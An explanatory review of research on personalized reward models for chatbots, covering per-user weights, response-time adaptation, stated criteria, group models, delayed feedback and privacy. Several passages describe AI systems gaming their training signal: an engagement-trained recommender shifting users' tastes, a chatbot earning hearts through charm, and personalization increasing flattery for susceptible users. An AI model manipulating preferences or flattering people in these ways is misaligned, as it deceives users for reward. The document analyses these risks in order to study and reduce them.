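A personalized reward model uses the same features to describe outputs for everyone but weights them differently for each person. Suppose the features of a joke are darkness and wordplay. Joke A has 0.9 for darkness and 0.1 for wordplay, and joke B has 0.2 and 0.8. Ann's weights are 2 for darkness and −1 for wordplay, so her score for A is 2 × 0.9 − 1 × 0.1 = 1.7, and her score for B is −0.4. The Bradley–Terry formula gives her an 89% chance of choosing A over B. Ben's weights are swapped, with −1 for darkness and 2 for wordplay,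 so his chance of choosing A is 11%.

In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) train one network on many raters' choices, labeled by rater. The network learns features shared by all raters, without anyone having to name them, and a set of weights for each rater. For a new user, the researchers freeze the features and fit only the weights, which are so few that 10 to 30 choices can be enough.

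Their theory supports asking many people a few questions each. If the number of raters is fixed, some error can remain no matter how many choices each one makes, because those raters may not represent everyone else.

To test the method, the researchers simulated users who each liked or disliked 13 measurable features of a text, such as its length and number of adverbs. Given ten choices by a new user, the model predicted about 70% of that user's other choices. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the same ten choices in a prompt, did no better than guessing. Fitting personal weights to features from an ordinary reward model, trained without data on who made which choice, was about as accurate as not personalizing at all. An ordinary reward model may therefore discard the qualities people disagree about.

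Another experiment used existing reward models in place of groups of real users. The personalized model matched or beat the ordinary one in most cases. But the researchers had kept only the examples on which at least three of the simulated users disagreed with the majority, which are the cases where personalization could help most.

### In-context reward adaptation

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, adapt to a new person without fitting any weights. The simplest version of their method works as follows:

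1. For each of the person's past choices, it takes the difference between the two options' features, and records the choice as +1 or −1.
2. It multiplies each difference by the choice and averages the results, which gives a rough profile of the person.
3. It multiplies the profile by a fixed table of numbers, learned from other people, to estimate the person's weights.
4. It applies those weights to a new pair of options.

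The third step causes errors for people unlike those in the training data. Suppose options differ by one unit on a single feature. The average recorded choice is 0.46 for a person with a weight of 1 and 0.91 for a person with a weight of 3. The second person's weight is three times the first's, but their profile is only about twice as large, so no fixed multiplier is right for both.

Sun and colleagues fix this with response times, since people usually decide faster when they have a strong preference. In their decision model, the average times for these two people are 0.23 and 0.15 units. Dividing the average choice by the average time gives 2 for the first person and 6 for the second, which restores the correct ratio.

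The table shows accuracy when the method used GPT-2, a small language model. "Familiar" people resembled those in the training data.

| Test | Familiar people, choices only | New kind of person, choices only | Familiar people, with times | New kind of person, with times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated people | 92.5% | 69.4% | 90.5% | 87.5% |
| Real people choosing food, 16 examples each | 67.5% | 63.1% | 71.0% | 70.5% |

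Sun and colleagues' conclusion that choices alone are not enough to adapt to unfamiliar people is too broad, because their proof applies only to a model that has to convert every profile with the same fixed table. If people follow the Bradley–Terry formula, how often they choose an option shows how strongly they prefer it, and the method that Barreto and colleagues use can recover the weights from enough varied choices.

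The food data came from 42 people who chose between pairs of gambles. Each gamble would give them one of two foods at random. The model's features were based on each person's earlier ratings of the foods, so it did not have to learn what anyone liked to eat. With chatbot answers, response times would also depend on reading speed, the length of the text and interruptions.

### Asking users for criteria

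Users could also describe their taste in words. Jia and colleagues, who found no unified preference in LMArena votes, built customizable reward models that take a list of criteria along with the request and two answers. Their four-billion-parameter model chose the answer that fitted the criteria about 95% of the time, compared with about 84% for GPT-4.1.

The criteria were reasons that GPT-4o had suggested for preferring each answer, and the test was whether the reward model could tell which answer a reason favored. The result therefore does not show that the model can predict a person's choices. When the researchers trained the same model without criteria, it predicted users' actual votes only 62% to 65% of the time.

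The experiment does show that ordinary AI judges don't fully follow instructions about taste. GPT-4.1 was right 96% of the time when the criteria favored the answer the user had chosen, but 89% when they favored the other one. The customizable model was equally accurate in both cases. The customizable model's rankings of chatbots also changed sharply with the criteria. DeepSeek-R1 ranked first of 12 for readers who want detailed analysis and last for those who want concise answers, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked the opposite way.

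A better test would have users write their own criteria before seeing any answers. Accuracy would probably be lower, especially for fiction and humor, where Spangher and colleagues found that stated criteria don't fully capture even a crowd's preferences.

Asking about a specific item can work better than asking about taste in general. MovieLens, a movie recommendation site, asked members how they expected to rate movies they had not seen. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared 551 of these guesses with the ratings the same members gave at least a day later. The guesses correlated with the ratings at 0.69, compared with 0.34 for the site's own predictions and 0.54 to 0.59 for recommenders the researchers trained. Adding the guess to all the automatic predictions reduced the average squared error by 26%. Members' earlier guesses about other movies did not provide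 the same benefit.

These people chose to answer, and then to watch and rate the movie. Members ignored 98.8% of the three million prompts. People can also judge a movie in advance by its trailer, cast and reputation, whereas nobody can judge a joke without hearing it. A chatbot could still ask whether a user is in the mood for a dark joke.

### Separate reward models for groups

Developers can also pool data from people with similar tastes. In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) used comparisons by 21 of the paid labelers who had judged Reddit summaries for OpenAI. They split the labelers into two groups by how similar their preferences were and trained a reward model for each group. The two models were accurate 53.2% and 52.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for one model trained on everyone's comparisons.

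These gains are tiny, and the paper gives no margins of error. All three models were also barely better than guessing, even though people largely agree on this task. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that the majority's choice matched the choices of each of the five most active labelers 81% to 87% of the time. The pooled model had therefore failed to learn most of the shared taste, and splitting the labelers into groups could not make up for that.

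### When knowing the person adds little

In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) directly tested how much personal weights contribute. They split each user's weights into a part common to all users and a personal part, then measured how accuracy changed when they removed the personal part. They used two datasets of real people's choices between chatbot answers: PRISM, with 1,029 users, and Community Alignment, from which they took 200 users with a median of 225 comparisons each.

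On Community Alignment, an existing reward model predicted 64% of choices and the new common weights predicted 67%. Adding personal weights made no detectable difference. When the researchers fitted personal weights to five choices by a new user, accuracy fell by 1.2 points. With more choices, it only returned to the level of the common weights.

*PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) tested a different method, in which a language model read examples of one evaluator's past judgments and predicted that person's next ones. The predictions were slightly better than when the model read examples from other evaluators.

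| Test | People | Accuracy without the person's own data | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eldagla and colleagues, planted preferences | 60 simulated | 52% | 91% |
| Eldagla and colleagues, Community Alignment | 200 real | 67% | 67% |
| *PERSONAJUDGE*, helpfulness, eight examples | Real evaluators | 48% | 53% |
| *PERSONAJUDGE*, harmlessness, eight examples | Real evaluators | 46% | 50% |

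These results conflict with the more encouraging ones partly because of whose preferences were tested. Simulated users have strong, consistent and often opposite preferences, while real users make careless choices and mostly agree that a clear, correct answer beats a confused one. The prompts matter too, because PRISM and Community Alignment contain general conversations rather than jokes or stories.

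Dong and colleagues call the possible gain the "room for personalization" and define it as the gap between how well a shared reward model can predict people's choices and how consistently people make them. The ratings collected by Leder and colleagues show how much this gap can vary. By the formula for converting correlations into the share of choices predicted correctly, a perfect universal score would predict 75% of one woman's choices between faces, and a perfect personal score would predict 85%. For abstract paintings, the figures would be 64% and 83%. If humor resembles abstract painting in this respect, the failure on general chatbot answers may be weak evidence about jokes.

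Too little personal data is a less convincing explanation, at least for Community Alignment, where personal weights did not help even the 37 users with 250 or more comparisons. PRISM has far fewer comparisons per user, so personal weights might have helped there with more data. Eldagla and colleagues also had only 200 people to learn the features on which users differ, and the theory by Barreto and colleagues suggests that more comparisons from the same people cannot fully replace more people.

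The features may also be part of the problem. Eldagla and colleagues described each answer using the internal numbers of an existing reward model that does not distinguish between users. They checked their method by planting preferences in those numbers, and it found them. This shows that the method can detect preferences the numbers represent, but the numbers may not capture how real people's tastes differ.

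A model's failure to predict individual tastes is weak evidence that people lack them. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) analyzed survey answers that 2,057 people gave on two occasions. About 55% of the variation left after subtracting each question's average answer came from stable differences in how particular people answered particular questions. Language models given detailed descriptions of these people failed to reproduce their individual answers. Surveys are not tests of taste, but the result shows that a model can miss stable differences between people.

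The choice of baseline explains some of the other disagreements:

- *PERSONAJUDGE* reports that the majority view of three evaluators predicts an individual's judgment 77% to 80% of the time, far better than the model does. But the individual is one of the three, so the majority must be right at least two-thirds of the time.
- *P-GenRM* (2026) reports gains of 2 to 3 percentage points on PRISM and Chatbot Arena, but over the best earlier method. A better general judge could produce the same gain, so the researchers would need to swap users' histories to show that personal information was responsible.
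- *LoRe* (2025), an earlier method with shared features and personal weights, had an error in its released code. It wrapped rejected answers in brackets and quotation marks but left chosen answers as plain text, so a reward model could pick the winner by its punctuation. When Eldagla and colleagues corrected this, accuracy fell from about 98% to 59%.

It also matters who supplies the ratings. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) trained reward models to judge how well answers suited particular users, and the models' scores correlated at only about 0.3 with human ratings. Those ratings came from trained annotators rather than the users themselves, and the annotators agreed with one another only moderately.

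### Offering several outputs

A system that can't predict a user's taste can show several outputs, such as four jokes, and let the user choose. This serves people better than showing one at random, but they have to read every option.

The ratings of faces and paintings give an idea of how many options a person would need to see to do as well as a universal score. If a perfect universal score picked the best of 100 abstract paintings, the expected gain for one person would be about 1.1 standard deviations. The person would gain about as much by picking a favorite from six paintings chosen at random. For faces, where people agree more, the person would need to see about 27.

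Even a random selection of options can suit people with unusual tastes better than a single option, as in the coffee experiment by Brodkey and colleagues. That experiment calculated enjoyment from existing ratings. Developers would learn more by randomly assigning users to receive either one joke or three different ones, then asking both groups how much they enjoyed the joke they ended up with and whether choosing was worth the effort.

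The outputs have to differ in ways that matter to users. Distributional preference learning can help find outputs that divide people, but if those outputs are six versions of the same joke, users have almost no choice.

### Penalizing changes in taste

Personal weights and menus address disagreement, but they don't stop a system from changing what people like. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to estimate such changes before releasing a recommender, and to train the recommender to avoid them.

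The researchers first train a network on users' past choices to infer each user's current preferences and predict how they will change. They then simulate how a new recommender would affect the same users. To discourage harmful influence, the training score adds up how well the recommendations suit three tastes: the user's taste at that moment, the taste the user started with, and the taste the user would have developed with random recommendations.

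The researchers tested this on simulated users whose choices became more predictable when their preferences moved toward certain values. A recommender trained to maximize long-term engagement pushed their preferences toward those values. The table compares that recommender with one trained on the combined score.

| Taste used to judge the recommendations | Engagement only | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
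| Taste at that moment | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Starting taste | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Taste after random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The combined score reduced engagement by 30% but produced recommendations that users would also have liked before the system influenced them.

For these results, the researchers gave the recommenders access to the simulated users' true behavior. When the recommenders trained on the network's estimates instead, the combined score still worked nearly as well. But the estimates understated the harm done by the engagement-only recommender. Its estimated total over the three tastes was 7.17, while the true total was 3.36. A developer who saw only the estimates would correctly choose the safer system but might not realize how much harm the other would do.

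No real users took part, and Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that a system would do better by changing its users. Random recommendations are an imperfect standard for natural change. A person who sees random poems may never learn to enjoy difficult ones, so the penalty could make a system less likely to introduce a taste the person would be glad to have.

### Training on delayed responses

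If first impressions are misleading, developers can train on what people do later, but they then have to wait weeks for each result. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a way to shorten the wait in a recommender. A statistical model predicts the final outcome from what has happened so far and updates the prediction as more data arrives. For example, if the goal is for listeners to return to a podcast often over two months, a listener who comes back three times in the first week raises the estimate immediately, and data from later weeks corrects it.

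In a randomized test on a service with hundreds of millions of users, this method did better than training on short-term signals or waiting for the full result.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) used heart reactions as the training signal for a chatbot, partly because they were correlated with whether users came back. A heart is still an immediate reaction, and training can break the correlation. The model may learn to earn more hearts by saying charming things, without making users more likely to return.

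Return visits are also an imperfect measure of enjoyment. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) notes that people may come back out of habit, compulsion or a lack of alternatives. Some video platforms ask users directly. In *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026), the question is "Are you satisfied with this video?" But users answer while watching, and very few answer at all.

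A more direct signal for humor or prose would come from asking the same person to rate the same style again after a month, even if they had stopped using the model.

### What personalization costs

Data on each user is scarce and noisy, so a model fitted too closely to a few of a person's choices can do worse than one that ignores them. Developers can start each user with the common weights and adjust them only as evidence about that user accumulates. This protects new users from guesses based on too little data, but people with unusual tastes wait longest for good results.

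Personalization can also damage abilities that everyone needs. Dong and colleagues compared eight methods on three datasets, two of them synthetic. The best personalized method was up to 6% more accurate than training a separate reward model for each person. But personalization lowered scores on tests of safety and reasoning by up to 20%, presumably because the reward models learned individual preferences at the expense of general standards.

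Flattery is a particular risk of personalization because some people reward it much more than others. Suppose half of users choose a flattering answer over an honest one 70% of the time and the other half do so 36% of the time, for an average of 53%. If both answers start out equally likely and the KL penalty has a strength of one-third, training with a shared reward model would produce the flattering answer 59% of the time. With personal reward models, the first group would get it 93% of the time and the second group 15%. Personalization would therefore reduce flattery for people who dislike it but increase it for those most susceptible to it.

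Common measures of personalization may not distinguish a chatbot that has learned a user's taste from one that has learned when to agree. *LikeBench* (Rahman, Sun and colleagues, 2025) scores chatbots on seven qualities that make them likable, including how well their humor and emotional tone suit the user, but it doesn't score honesty. The users were simulated, and most chatbots hardly became more likable over ten sessions. Any that did improve might have learned the user's sense of humor or only when to agree.

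To personalize its answers, a company also has to keep a record of what each person likes. Chen and colleagues cite research in which computers given people's Facebook likes judged their personalities more accurately than friends and spouses did. A record of someone's favorite jokes could be similarly revealing. Barreto and colleagues point out that developers can fit personal weights locally, away from the central system that learns the features. People would then have to share less data, though the weights would still describe them.

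### A separate feedback loop for each user

With a shared reward model, one user's choices can correct mistakes about another. But personal weights depend mainly on one person's choices between outputs that the system has selected for that person.

A comparison shows how much someone weights a feature only if the two options differ on that feature. If Ann's chatbot tells her only dark jokes, every pair she sees is about equally dark, so her choices provide almost no information about her weight for darkness. She could tire of dark jokes completely while the system's estimate of that weight stayed at 2. The system would still correctly predict which of two dark jokes she prefers, so its accuracy would not reveal the problem.

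*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) chooses the comparisons that should reveal most about a new user's weights. The same approach could help with existing users if developers treated old choices as less reliable than recent ones. Ann's chatbot would then occasionally offer her jokes that aren't dark. Some of these would be weak, but without trying them the system could not detect a change in her taste.

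Developers would also have to measure variety for each user separately, because each user can get less variety even as variety across all users increases, as happened in Spotify's podcast experiment.

### The case for a common standard

A single standard is better when people agree. Barreto and colleagues show in theory that if everyone has the same preferences, a reward model that distinguishes between users gains nothing and may need more data. A single standard also helps when users can't judge quality for themselves. For example, a well-written answer that contains a false claim would please users who miss the error, but an expert can catch it.

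But experts have their own tastes, and so do the people who write the rules for labelers. Dong and colleagues cite evidence that standard RLHF favors the views of highly educated people from Western democracies. The majority's preferences can also be a poor guide to an individual's. In one of Dong and colleagues' synthetic datasets, the majority's choice matched one simulated user's only 33% of the time, so the opposite choice would have matched more often.

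Developers can combine the two approaches by fixing some weights for everyone and letting users change the rest. Barreto and colleagues suggest adding agreed measures of safety and factual accuracy to the learned features. Developers could then give these measures the same large weight for every user, while the weights on darkness and wordplay varied from person to person. Someone would still have to decide which qualities belong in the fixed part. Accuracy is an easy case, but length is harder. LMArena treats a preference for long answers as a bias and adjusts its rankings to remove it, while Jia and colleagues treat it as a taste that a ranking should respect.
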